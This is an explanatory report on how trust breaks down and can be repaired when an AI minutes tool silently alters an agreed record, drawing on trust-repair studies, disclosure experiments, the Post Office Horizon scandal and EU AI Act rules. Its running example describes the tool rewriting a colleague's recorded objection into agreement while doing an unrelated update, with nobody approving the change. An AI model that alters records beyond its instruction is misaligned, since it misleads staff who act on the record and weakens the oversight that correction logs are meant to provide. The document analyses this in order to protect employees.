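Trust repair is anything someone says or does to restore trust after a breach. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) lists four common verbal methods and reports that studies of robots using them have produced mixed results. The table shows how each method would apply to Ruth's minutes and what would have to be true for it to deserve her trust.

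| Response | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "We are sorry that the tool changed your position." | Somebody accepts responsibility and corrects the page |
| Explanation | "The tool rewrites the whole page at each update." | Somebody has checked this by other means than asking the tool |
| Denial | "The chair changed that sentence, not the tool." | The chair or the version history confirms it |
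| Promise | "Future updates will leave agreed minutes alone." | Somebody has changed the software or its settings |

In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of apologies by AI systems published between 2020 and 2023. Drawing on research on human apologies, they listed 12 components, including accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, offering to put it right, resolving to change and following through. It is hard to say whether apologies work, because two studies may have tested very different messages. The review also describes early research in which an apology restored a machine's likeability better than its perceived intelligence.

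*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment where 30 participants worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. In one task the robot delivered bricks, and in the other it counted the bricks in a storage area and reported the number. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

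Most of the recovery came from ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence only partly recovered. This makes sense because an apology is no evidence that the next count will be right. The counting task resembles reading a record, because participants had to use a number they hadn't gathered themselves. But the robot hadn't hidden its failure, so the 38% may be too optimistic for a concealed edit.

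Verbal responses also seem to repair less trust after repeated failures. In Esterwood's own experiments, a robot in a virtual warehouse handed boxes to a person, who checked their serial numbers. The team lost time and points for each wrong box. After three wrong boxes, none of the four responses had fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. In another of the experiments, the responses made a significant difference to trust only after the second error, so the decline may not be steady. If a tool sends Ruth the same apology after each altered page, the apology may stop working.

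Denial was the least effective reply in the warehouse, but in the hiring experiments it was the better reply to an unproven accusation of fraud. This is probably because people in the warehouse had seen the wrong box themselves, whereas the students in the experiments had only hearsay. An altered record can put two colleagues in these two positions. If the vendor denied that the tool had changed the June sentence, Ruth would probably not believe it, but Owen might. A false denial could therefore restore the trust of the reader who is least able to protect himself.

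When robots apologised, denied blame or made promises, people rated the integrity of human-like robots lower than that of machine-like ones. Esterwood thinks this effect varies, but the finding gives vendors some reason to prefer a plain notice of the error to a chatty, remorseful message.

Restoring trust is worthwhile only if the tool deserves it. In the study with the camouflaged soldier, explaining why the aid might err increased reliance on it even when it was unreliable. Similarly, a moving apology for the June sentence would leave Owen worse off if the tool kept rewriting old pages and he stopped asking Ruth about them.

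It would be better to correct the page first, then change whatever allowed the edit, and then give employees evidence that the change worked. In the money game, four rounds of fair conduct repaired trust almost as well without a promise as with one among people who hadn't been lied to, but they could see what their partner did each time. The charity would have to let staff see how the tool behaves, for example by comparing its next ten updates with recordings and telling them the results. As in the earlier calculation, clean checks lower the probability that the tool is faulty, which an apology doesn't do.

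## When distrust spreads to colleagues and employers, and when use is compulsory

When Ruth tells Owen that the sentence about June is wrong, he may lose trust in people as well as in the tool. The chair approved the minutes, the charity expects staff to work from them, and the manager chose the software. Whom he blames matters because it is easier to stop reading the minutes than to stop working with the chair.

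### An adviser whose mistake someone catches

Kim and colleagues, who coined no remedy for people in Owen's position but did study how they assign trust, ran an experiment with 157 online participants. (This is the 2026 team that wrote about epistemic dependence, not the one that studied the tax accountant.) Each participant played a student planning courses for a new semester with a human adviser. They followed the exchange through screenshots and messages and had no way to check the adviser's guidance. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but the route there varied in two ways:

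- In some versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. In the others, there was nothing to correct.
- The adviser either worked alone with a rule book, could ask an AI assistant to check the schedule, or had an AI assistant that monitored the conversation and flagged mistakes automatically.

Participants then rated the adviser. Those who had seen an AI assistant also rated the assistant, and the two together as a team. The table shows average ratings of the adviser on seven-point scales.

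| Who checked the schedule | Willingness to use the adviser again: no mistake | After a mistake | Perceived expertise: no mistake | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 6.38 | 5.37 |
| The AI, when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 6.13 | 5.20 |
| The AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 6.01 | 5.45 |

Participants trusted the adviser less on every measure, even though the mistake never reached the final schedule. The mistake lowered their ratings of the adviser's expertise more than their ratings of the adviser's integrity and benevolence.

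Participants who saw the AI assistant catch the mistake trusted it about as much as those who saw it with nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that each correction showed both that the process could recover from a mistake and that the adviser had needed correcting.

The adviser's losses looked smallest with automatic monitoring, but the differences between the three arrangements weren't statistically significant. With fewer than 30 people in each version, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also saw the assistant only once, and it was always right, so they had little evidence of how reliable it was.

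This experiment tested human errors that someone corrected, not AI edits. Nobody saw the AI introduce a mistake or acted on a false record, as Owen did. The experiment does suggest that people who can't check advice mostly judge the person who gives it, even when software has done part of the work. If the same is true of minutes, Owen could lose trust in the chair over a sentence that the tool wrote. A second AI tool for catching errors might not reassure the charity's staff, since every catch would remind them that the minutes contained an error.

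### A tool the employer approved

Employees' trust in their employer can also extend to its tools. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced a new search tool for human resources (HR). Staff could ask about topics such as leave or benefits, and the tool either generated an answer with links to company documents or only listed search results. The old search system remained available. The researchers analysed search logs from both systems, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten.

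Many of the employees compared answers with the old system, opened the source documents or asked a colleague, especially when a mistake could affect their pay or leave. One interviewee said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer."

Others seemed to trust the answers because the tool belonged to the company. An interviewee who worked on pay and HR software thought colleagues "innately trust things internally" and trusted AI too much. This is one person's opinion of other people, but Ali and colleagues interpret the wider evidence the same way. In the survey, 13 of the 25 employees said they never or rarely opened the sources behind an AI answer, though some may have had questions too minor to be worth checking.

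The tool's product owner, however, said the company always told users they could use AI, "but the risk is on you", and wondered how to persuade people to use it on those terms. An employee could reasonably assume from the company's approval that somebody had tested the tool, and learn only after an error that she had been responsible for checking it.

This suggests that if staff accept a tool's answers because their employer approved it, a wrong answer also gives them reason to doubt how carefully the employer approves tools. Ruth might then doubt the charity's next choice of software. She would have reason to doubt the manager's ability if he had chosen the minutes tool without testing it, and his integrity if he had known that it rewrote old pages and had told nobody.

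That is an inference, because Ali and colleagues didn't measure trust in the company before and after an error. One of their findings suggests the opposite, since employees sometimes blamed the AI rather than their employer for poor answers caused by the company's outdated or badly organised documents.

The two studies may differ because employees dealt with the HR tool directly, whereas students dealt with the AI through an adviser. Minutes fall somewhere between these cases, since a tool writes them and a chair approves them. Owen might blame the chair if her name is at the bottom of the page, and the tool if the page has only the vendor's logo.

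### From one AI tool to another

Ruth's charity might also use AI to write case notes, and she could start to distrust those too. There is some evidence that distrust spreads within a single system. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident errors on one type of question also led people to bet less on another type. Kim and colleagues cite Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), who showed that trust can spread between stages of a workflow when people can evaluate some stages but not others. Neither result shows how far distrust would spread to a separate product.

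How far distrust should spread from one product to another depends on what the two have in common. In the earlier invented example, one discovered edit raised the chance that the minutes tool was faulty from 5% to 68%. Suppose the edit rates are the same as before, and the fault would lie in a component that the case-notes tool might share. If the case-notes tool doesn't share that component, its chance of being faulty is still 5%.

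| Chance that the tools share the component | Chance that the case-notes tool is faulty | Expected share of case notes edited |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 36% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 68% | 13.7% |

With the earlier checking threshold of 2.5%, even a one-in-ten chance of a shared component would justify checking the case notes, so some spread of distrust is reasonable. Extending it to a product that shares only the label "AI" with the minutes tool would be a mistake, but employees seldom know which products share a model or a vendor's editing software. Employers could help by telling them which ones do.

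### Branch accounts in the Post Office's Horizon system

The Post Office Horizon scandal in the UK is the best-documented case of people discovering that others could alter their work records remotely. Horizon is accounting and sales software, not AI. The government-owned Post Office introduced it across its branches in about 2000, and the computer company Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who are self-employed and run branches under contract, used Horizon to serve customers and account for the money they handled.

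In 2017, 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates brought a group action against the Post Office. The main judgment on the software, by Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, describes how branch accounting was supposed to work:

1. Each trading period lasts four or five weeks. At the start, the cash and stock in the branch should match the figures in Horizon.
2. Horizon records every transaction with a customer and every delivery of cash or stock.
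3. At the end of the period, it calculates how much cash and stock the branch should have.
4. The subpostmaster compares that figure with what is actually there.

If the branch had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office's contract terms required the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall. An error in the software could therefore look exactly like missing money. Subpostmasters could count the notes in the till but depended on Horizon for the total the notes had to match.

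Until 2010, the computers in each branch stored its transactions, copied them to one another and sent them to servers in data centres. A new version, Horizon Online, then moved all the data to a central database. Both versions kept a copy of the accounts outside the branch, beyond the subpostmaster's control.

Subpostmasters could see some changes to their accounts. From September 2005, the Post Office could issue a "transaction correction", such as a £9,000 debit for a wrongly entered sale of premium bonds, which the subpostmaster had to select and accept on screen. With remote access, however, someone outside the branch could alter its data without going through the subpostmaster.

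The two sides agreed to ask the court whether Fujitsu or the Post Office could insert, edit or delete transactions, apply fixes that affected branch accounts, or rebuild a branch's data. They also agreed to ask whether this could be done without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, and whether the system controlled who could do it and logged who did.

According to a summary of the judgment prepared for a Post Office board subcommittee, Fujitsu had wide powers to edit branch data remotely, under controls that the court considered "inadequate". The Post Office could insert transactions from inside a branch but not remotely. The court also found that the first version of Horizon was "not robust", and that both it and Horizon Online carried a "material risk" of bugs causing shortfalls.

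The power to edit accounts doesn't prove that an edit caused any particular shortfall. It weakened the branch totals as proof of missing money without showing that no money was missing, which in Pollock's terms means it undercut them but didn't rebut them. That matters a great deal in a prosecution for theft, because the prosecutor has to prove that somebody took the money.

### What Fujitsu's logs showed

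Fujitsu kept a log of each reported incident and another of known errors, with advice on how to deal with them. Both logs became important at the trial, and both contained evidence of faults that a subpostmaster couldn't have found by counting cash.

In January 2004, for example, a subpostmaster reported a discrepancy in his accounts. Fujitsu found that an earlier software fix had caused Horizon to double the value of his cheques when he declared them. Fujitsu gave him a workaround within two days, and Fraser found no lasting effect on the accounts. Still, someone who had checked Horizon before the software fix could have been wrong to trust it afterwards.

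In September 2010, another subpostmaster reported an £80 loss and blamed a system error. Fujitsu's support staff couldn't find any mistake he had made. His on-screen report let him request 60 days of transaction corrections but left out anything more than 40 days old. Fujitsu asked him for details, received none and closed the case as "no fault in product". One of its staff had written that confirming the older transactions would require archived data, but there was no evidence that anyone requested it. Fraser called the closing description misleading and concluded there was a bug.

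The logs also contradicted what the Post Office told the court. A Fujitsu employee had written in June 2010 that there was "a bug in the code" affecting the exchange rates on customer display boards. The Post Office argued that there was no evidence of a bug and that every issue in that category was user error. Fraser described those submissions as "verging on the extraordinary". The display fault was trivial, costing or saving a customer about 4p on a £1,000 exchange in Fujitsu's example, but blaming users for a fault that the Post Office's supplier had recorded was more serious.

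Fraser accepted that one of the foreign-currency incidents was user error, and several of the bugs he described had no effect on branch accounts. An employer can't settle a dispute by assuming that either the user or the software is always right.

### What the Post Office said about remote access

The truth came out slowly, partly because subpostmasters had to challenge the records one case at a time. In 2003, an expert appointed by both sides in an early dispute between the Post Office and subpostmaster Julie Wolstenholme reported that faults in Horizon could have caused the discrepancies. The Post Office settled that case but continued to pursue others. *Computer Weekly* reported problems with Horizon in 2009, the same year Bates launched a campaign group, and in 2012 the Post Office appointed forensic accountants to investigate.

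The claimants in the group action alleged that the Post Office had concealed its ability to access branch accounts remotely. Its lawyers drafted a response on remote access in Bond Dickinson's *Rider*. They wrote that the claimants had presented no evidence that the Post Office had caused a shortfall by misusing any of its remote access processes. They also argued that existing controls, including subpostmasters' diligent monitoring of their own accounts, gave satisfactory assurance of accuracy. They said the Post Office was still making enquiries about the alleged concealment.

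The Post Office accepted before the trial that Fujitsu could edit branch data remotely. Unmarked changes were hard to challenge because a subpostmaster could monitor the till every day and still not know whether someone elsewhere had altered a transaction. Subpostmasters had the least access to the data but had to produce the evidence, while the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for audit records. A tamper-evident log would have let both sides see whether the data had been changed after it was recorded.

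Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters based on faulty Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of the cases. Courts began to quash the convictions in December 2020, and legislation overturned many more in 2024. By the end of September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

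It is still unclear who at the Post Office knew what about remote access, and when. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) has published the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and compensation. A journalist who follows the case reported in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) that the rest would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and it doesn't seem to be out yet. For now, the judgment is a better guide to what Fujitsu could do than to whether particular people hid it.

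### When people can't stop using a system

Subpostmasters who lost trust in Horizon had to keep using it. They sold stamps, paid out pensions and took bill payments for the Post Office through the same system that produced their accounts. Even if a subpostmaster didn't believe a shortfall at the end of one trading period, they still had to open the next period in Horizon.

An incident from December 2005 shows how little choice subpostmasters had. A subpostmaster in Petersfield tried to accept a £9,000 correction for premium bonds on three different counters, but the screen froze. She told Fujitsu that unless it solved the problem by 14 December, she would be unable to move to the next trading period. The screen froze because the software couldn't split a 35-character piece of text with no spaces across lines. About 50 other branches reported the same fault that month. It didn't affect their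 balances, but some of them couldn't complete their accounts normally until Fujitsu supplied a workaround and then a fix.

Refusing to accept Horizon's figures could be ruinous. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, wouldn't pay a shortfall of £25,859. The Post Office sued him and won in 2007. He couldn't afford to pay the shortfall and £321,000 in legal costs, so he declared himself bankrupt.

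Nobody seems to have measured subpostmasters' trust in Horizon as they learned about its faults. Their use of it would have revealed very little about their trust, because they had to use it whether they trusted it completely or thought it was creating false debts. This is an extreme case of the difference between trust and reliance that Lee and See describe. An employer that makes an AI tool compulsory can't treat high use as evidence that staff trust it.

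The comparison with AI has limits. Most employees who find an altered record don't face prosecution, and Fujitsu could sometimes trace a Horizon fault to a specific piece of code, whereas a vendor may find it much harder to explain why a language model changed one sentence. But Ruth would face a similar problem of evidence if her manager treated the minutes as correct until she proved otherwise. She would have to challenge a record that other people controlled, perhaps with only her memory to support her.

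### Using AI at work without reporting its errors

In ordinary workplaces, too, using a tool may not mean trusting it. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, 19 of the 25 employees used the new HR tool daily or weekly. They rated it clearly more helpful than the old system (3.76 out of 5 compared with 3.12) but only slightly more trustworthy (3.92 compared with 3.72). People may use a tool because it saves time while still doubting its answers. The sample is very small, and Ali and colleagues surveyed it only once, so the results can't show whether trust fell as use increased.

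These employees could still turn to the old system. Without an alternative, an employee who distrusts a tool can complain about it or keep quiet. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at large UK organisations by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. 28% of employees had seen AI produce something at work that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, but 90% of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns.

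These figures don't fully support the article's headline. Some people report a problem even though they feel unsafe, and others say nothing because they are busy or think nobody will act. The question also covered much more than false records. Writer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because companies that worry about unsafe AI may buy a product marketed as giving them more control.

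Pressure to use AI could hide errors. According to the survey's report, employees might not speak up if they fear seeming resistant to innovation. In the survey, 16% said they used AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned. Of those, 40% said they were doing "whatever it takes" to finish their work, while others blamed poor-quality internal systems. An employer could therefore see AI use rising while some staff avoided the tool it had approved.

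A small number of complaints is also harder to interpret when staff don't report every edit they notice. Suppose the charity's manager has heard about one silent edit among the tool's 50 records, and staff notice half of all such edits. The table uses the same invented tools and starting chance as before.

| Share of noticed edits that staff report | Share of all edits the manager hears about | Chance that the tool is faulty | Expected share of records edited |
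|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 35% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 44% | 9.2% |

One complaint is fairly reassuring if staff report everything they notice, but if they report only a fifth of it, the tool is nearly as likely to be faulty as not. A manager who thinks staff are comfortable speaking up could use the first row when the third applies to the charity.

Encouraging people to speak up won't help much if nobody investigates what they say. Subpostmasters made between 12,000 and 15,000 calls a month about technical problems with Horizon, according to evidence at the public inquiry. Castleton, who was disputing his own shortfall, asked for details of such calls during his case, but the Post Office's side didn't disclose them. Its solicitor in the case later defended that decision, saying the request was onerous.

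## Telling people that AI wrote or edited a record

Subpostmasters had to find out for themselves that somebody outside the branch could alter their accounts. An employer can spare its staff that by telling them from the start what its AI tools do to records, though how much this helps depends on what the employer discloses. The table shows three kinds of disclosure that Owen might see when he opens the charity's minutes.

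| Disclosure | Example | What Owen could learn |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Any line might be wrong |
| Label | "An AI tool wrote these minutes." | Where the text came from |
| Change statement | "In May the tool replaced 'Ruth objected to the June date' with 'Ruth agreed to the June date'." | Which line to ask about, and its earlier wording |

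Only the change statement would have led him to go to Ruth before he booked the contractors. Most of the research is about warnings and labels. In some experiments, researchers also highlight the passages that AI wrote. This gives readers more information than a label does, but it doesn't show them the earlier wording.

### Why general warnings do so little

A general warning is the easiest disclosure for an organisation to add, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that it has the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and it didn't change how far they followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information, people trusted AI less in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced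 them about as much as before. The pop-up messages in the study of political opinions also failed to change writers' choices.

Even a warning that changes how people use AI may not help them use it better. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, which stayed on the screen. The disclaimer and two other measures each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Ruth had the same problem when she became wary of everything while sorting repair requests.

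Blanchard and colleagues found better results for cues that help people check an answer or show them where to look. In a large experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The review suggests that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

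If each line of the charity's minutes linked to the matching moment in a recording, and this cut the cost of a check from £5 to £1, the threshold for checking would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. The chance of an edit was already 1.5% before Ruth's discovery, so it would have made sense for staff to check the minutes all along.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. These descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task. For the minutes tool, a description might be "This tool sometimes records an objection as agreement." Owen would then know to ask Ruth about the June date without doubting the attendance list. Somebody would first have to test the tool to learn how it fails, and the description would need updating whenever the vendor changed the software.

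Little evidence supports such descriptions so far. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people check some types more than others. They also point out that an organisation that posts a disclaimer often promotes the same tool as reliable, which could cancel out the doubt the disclaimer was meant to raise.

### What people think of someone who admits using AI

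Unlike a warning about the tool, a label also gives readers information about the person who used it. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives figures for three of the settings.

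| Who used AI | Whose trust fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result. Trust still fell, even among people who knew AI well and used it often. A positive view of technology slightly reduced the loss of trust, according to their article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025).

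Trust fell furthest when people stayed silent about using AI and somebody else exposed it, for example with detection software. Ober gives no figure for this extra loss, so it is hard to say how much worse exposure is than disclosure.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason. They asked 94 US adults to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. The control group saw only a loading symbol before rating the director. The other participants saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and their average trust in him was 2.38, about 15% lower than the control group's 2.81.

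People who knew the director had used ChatGPT also rated his way of working as less typical, and rated him as less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think these judgements come in that order, because an unusual practice attracts attention and people then ask whether the person made an effort and meant what he wrote. The experiment can't establish the order, because the researchers measured all three judgements without varying them separately. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as writing with AI becomes normal.

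A dismissal letter is also a hard test, since most people would expect a manager to write one personally, but they don't expect minutes to be heartfelt. Ruth might still wonder whether the chair had bothered to read the minutes, and that doubt about effort seems the part of the explanation most likely to apply to minutes. The participants were also judging a stranger, while Ruth has worked with the chair for some time.

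Some people don't object to AI even in sensitive work. For the same paper, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate and 54 had none.

### When the penalty is smaller

Readers seem to care how much of a message AI wrote. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* describes a study in which Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 people emails from managers, with the AI-written or AI-edited passages highlighted. Light editing hardly affected how readers judged the managers. When AI had written most of an email, readers thought the manager was uncaring and less competent, and trusted them less. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails* reports that 83% of employees thought supervisors who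 sent a message of congratulations were sincere when they had used a little AI, compared with 40% to 52% when they had used a lot.

This appears to conflict with the finding that people lost trust even in someone who had used AI only for proofreading, possibly because Cardon and Coman's readers could see how little AI had changed, whereas others have to take a person's word that it was "only for proofreading". If so, a change statement could reduce trust in the chair less than a bare label would. The two studies also used different tasks and comparisons, so neither settles the question.

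The type of text matters as well. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, used a design closer to a discovery, because their 261 Japanese participants formed an opinion of the writer first:

1. Each participant read four texts, such as a thank-you letter, a diary entry or an operating guide, and rated the author of each.
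2. After each rating, the researchers told the participant what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, and highlighted those sentences.
3. The participant rated the same author again.

Ratings of the writers' trustworthiness, competence, care and likability generally fell. They fell most for social and personal writing, and less among people who knew more about AI. Minutes are more like the operating guide than the thank-you letter, so the drop in ratings for minutes may be fairly small.

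The researchers had in fact generated all of the texts with AI and chosen the highlighted sentences at random, so differences in the writing can't explain the result. Because no group learned about the AI before reading, the experiment can't show whether finding out afterwards does more damage than knowing from the start.

### When a label helps, and when it misleads

In some settings a label does no harm or even raises trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of unlabelled research summaries speculated about whether AI had written them. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers rated summaries written by a human and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust.

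That result may apply to offices where everyone knows that colleagues use AI. Most of the other experiments compare a labelled text with an unlabelled one that readers have little reason to question. If Ruth already suspects that AI wrote the minutes, she won't give the chair the trust that people give to human work, even if the minutes have no label, so adding one would reduce her trust less.

Findings from other fields also vary. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises experiments in which disclosure lowered trust for news tasks but both raised and lowered it in advertising. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels with different amounts of detail on news readers and found that only some labels lowered trust. It describes a trade-off between readers' trust in AI-assisted news and their wish for more openness.

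Many people want more than a label. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* cites focus groups in which people asked for fuller disclosure when AI had done something substantial. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed Microsoft staff about what they owe each other when they share work done with AI. For 118 people (11.9%), disclosure meant saying both that they had used AI and how much it had contributed. Another 50 (5.0%) objected to any special duty to disclose AI use.

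A label may lower readers' trust in the writer without protecting the readers. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Rae in which a label left people's trust in the quality of a text unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. If readers of minutes respond similarly, Owen would think less of the chair but still believe the sentence about June.

A label could even push trust in the wrong direction. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment by Teng Lin in which labels made true social media posts about science less credible to readers and false ones more credible. This is a single study, and posts from strangers are very different from a team's own minutes. But readers can't learn from a label alone which statements are true, so there was little reason to expect it to improve their judgement.

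### Editing a text after learning that AI wrote it

The chair who approves the minutes might also check a draft more carefully if she knew that AI had written it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with research abstracts. They took the abstracts of 45 computer science papers and had AI write another version of each. People with relevant expertise then edited either the original or the AI-written abstracts for an imaginary conference, and earned more if reviewers accepted the result. The researchers told only some of the editors where their abstracts had come from.

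Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. Editors who knew the source edited both types by similar amounts, mostly because they changed the human abstracts less than the other editors did. Knowing that AI had written an abstract only slightly affected how much they edited it, which is discouraging for an employer who hopes a label will lead to closer checking.

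The label did affect how some people edited. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed keystrokes from 869 editing sessions in the same experiment. Editors with at least a master's degree restructured abstracts less (down 16.1%) and replaced words and phrases more (up 18.8%) when they knew that AI had written the abstracts. The changes went the other way when they knew that a person had written them. People with less education edited both types of abstract in much the same way.

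Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Editors may also have thought that an AI draft wasn't worth restructuring, or that its structure was already sound. Correcting the sentence about Ruth would only require replacing a few words, so less restructuring might not harm the minutes. It matters more whether the chair would notice that the sentence was false, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers matched the content of the two types of abstract and didn't plant errors for editors to find.

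### Disclose now or risk discovery later

These findings leave the chair with a dilemma. If she tells staff that AI writes the minutes, they may trust her a little less from that day. If she says nothing, she loses no trust unless somebody finds out, and then she probably loses more. Considering only her own standing, silence is the better bet when:

chance of discovery × loss if discovered < loss from disclosing

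Suppose disclosure would reduce trust in her by 18%, the middle of the three falls Ober reports, and exposure would reduce it by 45%, an invented figure. Silence would then reduce trust less on average if the chance of discovery is below 18/45, or 40%.

The chance that any one set of minutes gives her away may be tiny, but the overall chance grows with each set. The table uses a 2% chance for each set, independent of the others.

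| Sets of minutes | Chance that somebody finds out | Expected loss from silence | Loss from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 8.2% | 18% |
| 26 | 41% | 18.4% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 28.6% | 18% |

With weekly minutes, disclosure becomes the better choice after about six months. If exposure reduced trust by only 25%, that would take more than a year. If minutes are as unemotional as they seem, the penalty for disclosure could be well under 18%, and disclosure would become the better choice much sooner.

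A serious objection is that the chair may not be the one harmed by her silence. She might expect to leave within six months, or think that nobody will ever notice. Silent edits are hard to spot, so she could be right. The charity would still be harmed by errors that nobody looks for. With the £1 check described above, staff who knew that AI had written the minutes could save the charity nearly £2 per record on average, or almost £100 over 50 records, if their checks caught every edit. That saving would not make up for the trust the chair lost by telling them.

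Employees who disclose their AI use could also lose out to those who stay silent. Schilke and Reimann warn that a duty to disclose penalises those who comply, so they recommend strict enforcement. They have also suggested using AI detectors to enforce the duty, and fostering a workplace culture that treats AI use as normal, which could reduce the penalty.

Detectors seem a poor fit for records, because the employer already knows which tools it has installed and could have the minutes tool label every page automatically. The chair would no longer have to choose between honesty and her reputation, and staff would see the same label on everybody's minutes. That might reduce the penalty for any one person, although the experiments described here tested disclosures about particular people's work, not a label on everything.

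### Disclosure duties towards employees

The EU AI Act contains the best-known legal duties of this kind, but they mostly miss cases like Ruth's. Article 50 sets the Act's transparency rules, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its main duties are these:

- Suppliers must make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is AI, unless this is obvious.
- Suppliers must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and some systems already on the market have longer to comply. The duty doesn't cover standard editing help or systems that don't substantially alter the text or meaning they receive.
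- Organisations must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

An employee who asks a chatbot about leave should therefore know that no person is answering. But a mark that only software can read wouldn't alert Owen, and the charity doesn't publish its minutes. Article 50 doesn't seem to require anyone to tell him that the tool changed a sentence.

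The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. In employment, high-risk systems include those used to choose job applicants, decide on promotions or dismissals, or monitor performance. This requirement isn't in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027. Even then, the rules probably won't cover an ordinary minutes tool, but they might if the charity used it to assess how well people did their tasks.

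An employer that warns of possible errors can still be responsible for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. That case involved a customer, and different law could apply to a dispute between an employee and an employer over an altered record.

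## Correction logs and proof that a record is unaltered

If Ruth and the charity ended up in a formal dispute over the June sentence, a label saying that AI wrote the minutes wouldn't settle it. They would need the earlier wording and some account of how it changed. A correction log lists what changed in a record, when, by whom or what, and why. Here is an entry that would have been useful in May:

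| Field | Entry for the altered minutes |
|---|---|
| Old text | "Ruth objected to the June date because a trial transfer lost some phone numbers." |
| New text | "Ruth agreed to the June date, subject to a further trial." |
| Time | 6 May, 16:10 |
| Made by | The minutes tool |
| Instruction | "Tick off the boiler inspection", typed by the chair |
| Approved by | Nobody |
| Reason | None recorded |

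The instruction matters nearly as much as the two wordings, because it helps readers distinguish edits that look identical. If the chair had typed "Record that Ruth now accepts June", the cause would probably be a misunderstanding between two people. But when the instruction is about a boiler and the edit changes Ruth's position, the tool probably made the mistake.

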